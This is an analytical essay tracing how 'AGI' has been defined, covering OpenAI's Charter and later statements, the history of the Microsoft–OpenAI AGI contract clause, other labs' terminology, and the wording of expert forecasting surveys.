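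OpenAI's own filing in the case is weak evidence that the labor idea was there from the start. According to the filing, Altman and Brockman already thought of AGI in 2015 as both "generally smarter than humans" and better than people at most economically valuable work. But lawyers wrote the filing ten years later for one side of a lawsuit, and the founding statement contains only the first of these two ideas.

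### OpenAI's later statements

After using a labor definition in its Charter, OpenAI went back to cognitive wording for general readers just as it was starting to sell products. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an undated page introducing the company, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." The page is later than the Charter because it mentions OpenAI's capped-profit structure, which dates from 2019, and its service for developers.

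Altman has disparaged the term for years. In a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said he preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, which offered "more specific grounding" (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). The levels run from chatbots through reasoners and agents to "innovators," which can help with invention, and "organizations," which can do the work of a whole organization. The fourth level is close to a research definition of AGI, and the fifth is close to a labor definition. Altman said that some people would call each of the five levels AGI.

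In August 2025, Sam Altman said the term "AGI" was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). He later told the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined that" (Windows Central), although OpenAI had defined it in 2018. He also told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it," and a few days later explained that this was "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" (TechYes, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*).

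On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), under Altman's name. It uses the term AGI twice, without defining it, while the Charter uses the term twelve times. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise online, described the change as a move from the future toward the present. The new principles show more economic worry than the Charter does. Altman writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. If such worry had been pushing OpenAI to define AGI in terms of labor, this document would have been a natural place to do so, but it doesn't include the labor definition.

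OpenAI's plan, published on June 8, 2026, is even harder to fit to the hypothesis. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want," because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect people to keep setting direction and deciding what is worth doing. Yet the first of the company's three goals is to build an automated AI researcher. They believe that by March 2028, AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff may do a significant fraction of its research. The other two goals are to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI."

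These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can automate research without automating everything, and Altman and Pachocki want the automated researcher to remain "steerable" and "accountable." But research is among the most open-ended work people do, and they expect AI's contribution to research to determine the pace of progress. The plan puts the milestone from the self-improvement family of definitions first, eight years after the company defined AGI by labor. "AGI" has also become a product that a person can own. Under the Charter's definition, that would mean giving everyone a system that outperforms people at most paid work, which is hard to reconcile with a growing role for human judgment.

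Brockman did not return to the old definition in his September 2026 announcement either. He ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Siegler, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect. Franzen (2026) included the Charter's definition as background in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

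The results OpenAI released would not have settled whether Astra met that definition. Franzen reports scores of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The test closest to ordinary office work was OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. On part of it, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores do not show how either model would do against human workers across the economy. OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese also expected "humans directing the work at a much higher level," which leaves some doubt about whether "highly autonomous" would apply.

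Days before the launch, Altman reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The quotation needs some caution because its source, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), is an AI-written blog post that draws on The Guardian and does not name the podcast. But the quotation fits what Altman had been saying since January 2025. The AGI label apparently had no practical consequences, though Hermes also reports that OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced abilities because of its cybersecurity rating.

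Altman did use the language of work that month when he talked about starting companies. He told Axios that with Astra, anyone who wants a company has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise" (The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*). He presented this as an advantage for would-be employers.

The table lists the audience and family for each of OpenAI's texts. None of the texts gives worry about jobs as the reason for its wording.

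| Date | Text | Main audience | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Founding statement | Public and researchers | Cognitive |
| 2018 | Charter | Public, staff and policymakers | Labor, with autonomy added |
| After 2018 | Company introduction page | Public | Cognitive |
| 2025 | Court filing | Judge and opposing side | Cognitive and labor |
| April 2026 | Principles | Public | No definition |
| June 2026 | Plan | Public | No definition; the first goal is AI research |
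| September 2026 | Brockman's briefing | Reporters | No definition |

### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a research paper from Google DeepMind, reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's Charter. Meredith Ringel Morris wrote it with colleagues including Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. They liked the Charter's focus on what a system can do and thought economic value might be a usable measure. But they objected that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also thought the wording implied that a system had to be deployed before it counted as AGI. The second objection is weaker, since "outperform" can describe an ability that nobody has yet put to use.

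Their alternative was a grid with two axes. One separates narrow systems from general ones, which can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other compares a system's performance with that of people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
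| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

To earn a general rating, a system has to perform at that level on most of the tasks. The grid specifies which people to compare the system with, which "outperform humans" does not, but someone still has to choose the tasks and interpret "most." The Charter makes autonomy part of AGI, while Morris and colleagues treated it separately, as a choice about how people use a system. They listed mass displacement of workers as one risk of giving AI more autonomy. Worry about jobs therefore appears in the paper as a reason to be careful about deployment, but it does not affect the definition.

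The ratings in the grid describe AI systems as of 2023. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems with people on each. Separate results for each ability describe uneven capabilities better than one overall level does. The framework keeps the company within the cognitive family of definitions.

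### Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he considers it imprecise and full of science fiction associations. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead about "powerful AI," a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

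This definition is mainly cognitive and uses research as its standard of excellence. It has a labor element because it compares the system to a remote worker, but it does not require the system to outperform people at most jobs. Anthropic used similar wording in its March 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, which also urged the government to prepare for economic disruption. Amodei has publicly warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. If worry about jobs led people to define AGI by labor, he would be likely to do so.

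At Meta, objections to replacing workers moved the wording away from replacing labor. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter from July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence toward "automating all valuable work," while Meta wants it to help people pursue their own goals. He probably drew this contrast because he expected readers to dislike the idea of automating all work. The letter gives no test for superintelligence, so it belongs to none of the four families.

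Microsoft's wording has varied with the audience. In a November 2025 essay meant to reassure the public, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, described a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people, stay within limits and avoid a high degree of autonomy. He left out the labor standard, and his description was nearly the opposite of the "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's charter. Three months later, he used the labor standard in the Financial Times, a business newspaper whose readers include potential customers. He said Microsoft was pursuing "professional-grade AGI" and predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

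## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

From 2019 until April 2026, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its intellectual property (IP), meaning its models, products and methods. A provision known as the AGI clause excluded AGI from those rights. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its claim to later technology.

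The companies rewrote the clause several times. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) puts the public versions in chronological order, and later reporting fills some of the gaps.

| Version | Who decided | Test | What a declaration would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforming people at most paid work | Microsoft's license would not cover AGI |
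| 2023 | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft would lose access to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | Not disclosed | Microsoft would lose revenue payments, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
| February 2026 | Same | Same | Same |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

### The 2019 agreement

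On July 22, 2019, OpenAI publicly announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and that OpenAI would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, defined AGI by expertise rather than labor, as a system that could master a field as well as the world's experts and more fields than any one person. He compared it to a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach.

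The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short item from The Verge, reported that the 36-page agreement used the labor wording of OpenAI's Charter. This bound the companies to a standard about work, although the public announcement had described a polymath. If OpenAI had been using the labor wording to address public worry about jobs, the announcement would have been the place to include it. This is only limited evidence, though, because the Charter had been on OpenAI's website for more than a year and its definition was the obvious one for lawyers to copy.

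OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, The Information reported, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The concession became more serious as Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Microsoft had also built its AI assistant, Copilot, on OpenAI's technology, so a decision by OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from the next generation of models behind its own products.

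Accounts conflict on how much Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI's board declared AGI. In late 2024 a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The Information later reported that only a declaration by the board could end Microsoft's access before 2030. The later account is more plausible. When the companies revised the deal in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft's rights "now" included models built after AGI, which suggests that the earlier rights did not.

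### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies added a profit test, which The Information reported in December 2024 in a passage that Willison quotes. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the maximum they could receive. That amount was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder describes the profit requirement as an addition to the labor wording, so a system would have had to meet both. Wired reported in 2025 that the contract called the new threshold "sufficient AGI" and that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have reached it.

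The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's capped-profit structure, which limited how much each investor could earn. It was the amount at which the early investors would have received everything OpenAI had promised them, not an estimate of what a machine as intelligent as a person would be worth. In 2023, the finance columnist Matt Levine had imagined such an arrangement ending with OpenAI building a superintelligence, then saying "bye" to its investors with a check for their capped return.

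Microsoft had good reason to want this test, because it would keep its access until OpenAI could pay it in full. But the test is less precise than it looks, because the reported wording, "ability to generate," requires a forecast of what a system could earn, not just an audit of profits already made. The two companies had opposite interests in that forecast.

OpenAI was far from earning $100 billion in profit when Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, OpenAI would have needed ten such quarters to reach the threshold. When the threshold became public in 2024, the company did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

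### Why a contract needs something countable

A vague definition of AGI causes more trouble in a contract than in research. Little happens when researchers disagree about the definition, but each party to a contract has a financial reason to interpret it in its own favor, and a court may have to choose between the interpretations.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, in which investors take on the risk of a rare disaster in exchange for payments. Early contracts were unclear, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over what the bond covered. Catastrophe bonds have since moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a specific location. Similarly, companies that buy makers of experimental drugs sometimes promise an extra payment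 if the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

The labor definition of AGI is hard to apply because it has no simple measure. Reuters asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance at work before employers had put it to use, or while legal or ethical constraints were slowing its adoption. It adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. Profit avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't measure how well a system does human work.

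A hypothetical theorem prover solves famous open problems in mathematics. A few hundred universities and companies pay for it, and it makes $50 million a year in profit. A second hypothetical system, an office assistant, writes emails and summaries slightly worse than a competent clerk would. It has 500 million customers and makes $60 a year from each, or $30 billion in total.

| | Labor test | Profit test |
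|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Fails, because mathematics is a tiny share of paid work | Fails, because it would need 2,000 years to make $100 billion |
| Office assistant | Fails, because competent workers do better | Passes in three years and four months |

Under the profit test alone, the office assistant would count as AGI even though it is worse than a competent person at everything it does. The theorem prover fails both tests, though it comes much closer than the assistant to meeting a research-based definition. If the contract required a system to pass both tests, as The Decoder's account implies, neither system would qualify.

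A system could also pass the Charter's labor test for AGI and fail the profit test. If four companies each had an AI that did most jobs better than people, competition might push the price down to roughly the cost of the computing, and none of them would make $100 billion. Profit is still a sensible way to decide when investors have been paid enough.

### The unreleased paper on five levels

Wired reported in June 2025 that an unreleased OpenAI research paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, had become an issue in the companies' negotiations. The paper described stages of AI progress rather than a single threshold for AGI. According to Wired's sources, its specific statements about those stages could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect the partnership.

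The concern makes sense given a similar scale, running from chatbots to "organizations," that OpenAI showed its employees at a meeting in July 2024. Managers told them that OpenAI was only on the verge of level two. Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI was the fourth level or perhaps some sixth level that OpenAI had not listed. The Decoder matched the Charter's definition to the fifth and highest level.

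Publishing the scale could have weakened OpenAI's position in the talks. If the fifth level was AGI, a company approaching the second could hardly threaten to declare AGI soon, and Microsoft could have cited the scale against any early declaration. Publication would also have helped the public by letting outsiders check OpenAI's progress against its own words.

### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit business, and the two companies negotiated the clause as part of the deal. Under the terms announced on October 28 (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

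A declaration of AGI would also have had less effect. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights at AGI, including its position as the only cloud company through which developers could reach OpenAI's models.

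The largest remaining consequence of verifying AGI was probably the end of the revenue share. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Reuters, and was to continue until the panel verified AGI. Verification would therefore save OpenAI billions of dollars at Microsoft's expense. Neither company could credibly judge the question alone, which is a good reason to appoint outsiders.

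But the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. On a joint podcast, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made clear that they had no shared definition or timeline. The panel would still need a definition, and if it had only the labor wording, it would face the same questions about "most" and "economically valuable" that OpenAI's board had faced.

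The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies set these limits well above what the leading systems of the time had used for training. Computing power is easy to count, so these limits were much less open to dispute than the definition of AGI.

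### Amazon and the end of the clause

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included up to $50 billion from Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the new deals did not change their partnership. It said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same." The companies still did not publish the definition.

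Amazon's investment may have had an AGI condition of its own. GeekWire found in regulatory filings that Amazon would invest $15 billion first and that two events could force it to invest the other $35 billion. One was OpenAI's going public, and the other was a milestone that the companies had blacked out. The Verge and others speculated that the milestone was AGI. GeekWire took Altman to be ruling this out when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," though that remark is consistent with a payment that starts at AGI. Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI's either going public or achieving AGI.

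OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud led to the next revision. Microsoft thought this might violate its contract, and Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's license still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." GeekWire cites a report that the cap was $38 billion.

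The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) read it the same way. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) adds that the expert panel was gone too and that OpenAI might never have to announce whether it had reached AGI. Brockman said in September that the term no longer had any contractual effect, which supports their reading.

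OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to define AGI using a description of work, a sum of money and a panel of judges. They eventually gave up on defining it and used dates and a dollar limit on payments, which leave almost nothing to argue about. This fits the explanation that people who need to apply a definition move toward whatever they can measure.

### Safeguard or bargaining tool

The argument that the clause protected the public starts with the fear that one company would own AGI, which Fortune (2019) listed among Elon Musk's worries when it reported on Microsoft's first investment. OpenAI needed a rich partner but did not want to sell that partner the technology OpenAI considered most important for humanity. Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI, reproduced by HackerNoon, quotes the company's website as promising that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft."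 The board of a nonprofit, which had a duty to its mission, held the power to declare that AGI had been achieved.

OpenAI had given its other investors similar warnings. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet that advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The term sheet also warned that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. These warnings make it plausible that OpenAI meant the AGI clause as a real limit on Microsoft.

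As a safeguard, however, the clause had a large gap, because it kept AGI from Microsoft but did not require OpenAI to share AGI with anyone else. The public would have had to trust OpenAI's board to use the technology well, and to declare that the company had reached AGI even though this would anger its largest investor.

The main evidence that the clause was a bargaining tool is when it changed. OpenAI and Microsoft added the profit test in the year of the $10 billion investment. They added the panel when OpenAI needed consent for its restructuring, and removed the remaining conditions when OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon. No version followed a published finding about how close AI was to human ability. The Decoder calls AGI a "bargaining chip" for this reason.

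Nadella's public statements also matched Microsoft's interests. He dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10 percent growth in the world economy as the real benchmark, a standard high enough that it would have let Microsoft keep its rights for a long time. Altman had less reason to disparage the term, since declaring AGI would have helped OpenAI. Yet in an October 2025 exchange with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, he preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two said they would "define what that means" when the time came, The Decoder reported.

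The clause probably began as a safeguard and became a bargaining tool once it was valuable. In 2019 it was a small concession for Microsoft and gave OpenAI little leverage, so the simplest explanation is that the motive was sincere. Six years later OpenAI was willing to let Microsoft use models built after AGI in return for a corporate restructuring. By April 2026 most of the protection was already gone, and the companies were mainly negotiating who would pay whom.

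### Whether worry about jobs played any part

Nothing in the public record connects any version of the clause with public worry about jobs. In the trial exhibits that The Verge listed through May 1, 2026, the founders argue about who would control AGI, how to keep it safe, how to catch up with Google DeepMind and where to find the money. In a text message from May 2023, Musk worried that the Microsoft deal would give Microsoft "de facto control over AGI."

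Two of the exhibits come closer to the subject, though neither concerns the definition of AGI or the contract with Microsoft, which came later. In November 2015, when the founders were choosing a name for their lab, Musk liked the idea of honoring Alan Turing but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, which "sounds too much like we are replacing humans." He wanted to avoid the language of replacement because of how he expected the public to react. In July 2017 Musk's adviser Jared Birchall directed a $250,000 grant to a study of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that some propose as a response to automation.

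The trial was not designed to reveal such a motive. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail because the case was about a charitable trust, The Information reported. Negotiators might also leave public opinion out of a contract even if they had considered it. The companies have not published the full agreements of 2023 and 2025.

OpenAI and Microsoft put the labor definition into their contract in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The only test they are known to have added after the release was based on profit, and Microsoft had a financial reason to want it whatever the public thought about jobs.

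## How surveys of experts and forecasters worded the question

People who survey AI experts faced much the same problem as the lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft. They needed to describe a very capable AI system in words that people with different ideas about intelligence could all accept. Many of them described it in terms of human work years before ChatGPT.

### From human-level intelligence to human professions

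Earlier polls had mostly asked about cognitive ability. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe several in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when to expect "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level." At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, organizers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41 percent of those who answered chose "never." In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked about "human-level machine intelligence."

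Müller and Bostrom dropped this language for their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ..." This is close to Nilsson's employment test. Bostrom had moved from a cognitive wording to a labor wording in under two years. He and Müller said they found "human-level intelligence" elusive and thought it put some experts off, so they based the definition on behavior. They also avoided existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because these would link the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They did not give public worry about jobs as a reason.

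Parts of the new wording were unclear. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most," including whether they meant most professions or the professions in which most people work. OpenAI's Charter left the same question open five years later.

The survey invited 549 people, of whom 170 replied, and their median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The objection is fair, but the leading researchers' median was 2050, only ten years later. The 2017 study asked about both HLMI and which occupations computers could take over. By then, worry about jobs was probably helping to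 spread survey wording that linked machine intelligence to occupations.

Surveys still asked about self-improvement. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence by its ability to do human work, then asked separately how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that milestone. The median answer was 75 percent.

### Every task or every occupation

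Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." This standard is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it replaces "most" with "every" and adds a condition about cost. Grace and colleagues write that such machines would have "profound social consequences," which is the closest the paper comes to explaining the economic wording.

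Some respondents got a different question, about "full automation of labor." They had to say when *all* occupations would be fully automatable. An occupation counted as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ..." According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organizers asked about human-level AI in several ways to reduce the bias from any single framing.

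The 2023 survey was the largest of the three. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, 15 percent of those contacted. Each person who got a timing question gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

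| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates seem to be in the wrong order. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the chance of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations, so no respondent need have contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

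Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have answered the occupation question by predicting when employers would *use* the machines, although the instructions said "Think feasibility, not adoption."

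Finally, the order of the questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for automating all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, their own field.

Disruption to science is the least convincing of these explanations, since people would have to think a very long interruption was likely. The order of the questions could matter much more, because it led people to look for exceptions. Suppose someone thinks of 20 difficult occupations and gives each a 95 percent chance of being automatable by 2060. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 20 will be automatable is about 36 percent. A person who is asked about "every task" may picture one very capable machine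 and not make this calculation.

The later date for occupations may also be partly reasonable if a whole job can be harder to automate than its separate tasks, as Garicano and colleagues' work on bundles implies. Machines might then beat radiologists at each listed task long before they could replace a radiologist.

Two wordings of a labor definition that most readers would treat as the same can put AGI either within the careers of people now at work or after their deaths. The choice of wording made more difference than the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which coincided with a 13-year change in the date for tasks. The form of the answer also had a large effect. People who gave a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. News reports usually quote only the date for tasks. *How should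 we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) argues for combining the answers to both questions.

In a 2019 survey, another group tried to remove some of the ambiguity. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it defined human-level machine intelligence as machines "collectively" able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks were those in O*NET, the US government database that Frey and Osborne had used. Because the definition counts what machines can do collectively, many narrow programs could still qualify together, as they could under Nilsson's test.

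### Transformative AI and PASTA

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) instead defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was about to make AI risk a priority, so he wanted to know how many people a technology would affect and how deeply. For that purpose, it did not matter whether the AI was conscious or resembled a human mind.

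This definition leaves much to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. An AI system qualifies if it meets any of three conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that drives a change of that size.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
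- It is itself the main driver of such a change, for example as a surveillance system or a weapon.

Replacing labor is therefore only one of three ways to qualify. Karnofsky also avoided an ambiguity in the Charter by accepting a majority of either jobs or wages. In the earlier example of clerks, nurses and surgeons, a system that replaced only the clerks would qualify because they hold most of the jobs, although they earn 27 percent of the pay.

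Karnofsky preferred this concept to AGI because AI might transform the world with only a few abilities. A system that greatly sped up science could do so even if it was useless at most jobs. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as change comparable to the industrial revolution. It objects similarly to defining AI by "economically useful work," because nobody has said exactly what that includes. Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that most people misunderstood its definition, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound ordinary.

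Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, later focused on one kind of transformative AI, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement." PASTA is one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It might not be able to clean a house or run a reception desk. The definition sets no minimum speed-up.

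PASTA belongs with the research and self-improvement definitions because AI research is part of science and technology. Karnofsky's focus moved from a list that included ordinary jobs to research alone, which is the opposite of the change the hypothesis describes. He is only one writer, but he is influential among people who study AI risk.

### The Future Fund's definition

The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, combined these ideas in September 2022, when it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would change or improve its views about AI. FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that they would probably never be paid.

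Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world in which AI could fully replace human labor. In that world, for any job a person can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. The fund would count AGI as developed once AI systems caused an equally profound transformation. AI did not have to replace every worker, so a world in which people still provided emotional support could qualify. PASTA would probably qualify too.

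The fund started from a labor definition, then accepted any equally drastic change. Human extinction caused by AI "automatically counts," although it might never appear as growth in economic output. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore be AGI even if it could never do a clerk's job. Beckstead did not want contestants to become attached to one statistic that might stop being informative if the world became strange enough.

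The fund mainly worried about losing control of AI and the concentration of power. It estimated a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, a 15 percent chance that loss of control would cause extinction or a similar disaster. People who defined AGI by cheap labor were therefore not necessarily thinking about unemployment. Beckstead and Karnofsky used economic terms to describe how much the world would change, while Müller and Bostrom used professions to make their question neutral. Their explanations support the idea that people chose labor wording because it was easier to apply. All of them wrote before ChatGPT's release.

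### The newest questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, has the most detailed recent wording. Karnofsky complained in 2016 that people answered expert surveys off the cuff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts in LEAP's first three rounds spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

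The panel was first asked about AGI timelines in a round from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it will not rise as workers get better tools.

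| Source | What AI must be able to do | Compared with | Cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | Not specified | Even chance by 2040 |
| Beckstead, 2022 | Any job, or cause an equally large change | Anyone who can do the job | $25 an hour or less | 20% by 2043, 60% by 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task | Human workers | Less than a worker | Even chance by 2047 |
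| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation | Human workers | Less than a worker | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every office-type occupation | A top-tenth professional | Up to five times a worker | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The cost conditions alone can determine whether a system meets a survey's definition. If a receptionist costs $15 an hour and an equally good AI system costs $20, the system meets the price limits of the Future Fund and LEAP but not that of Grace and colleagues. If a lawyer costs $200 an hour and an equally good system costs $60, the system meets Grace and colleagues' limit but not the Future Fund's.

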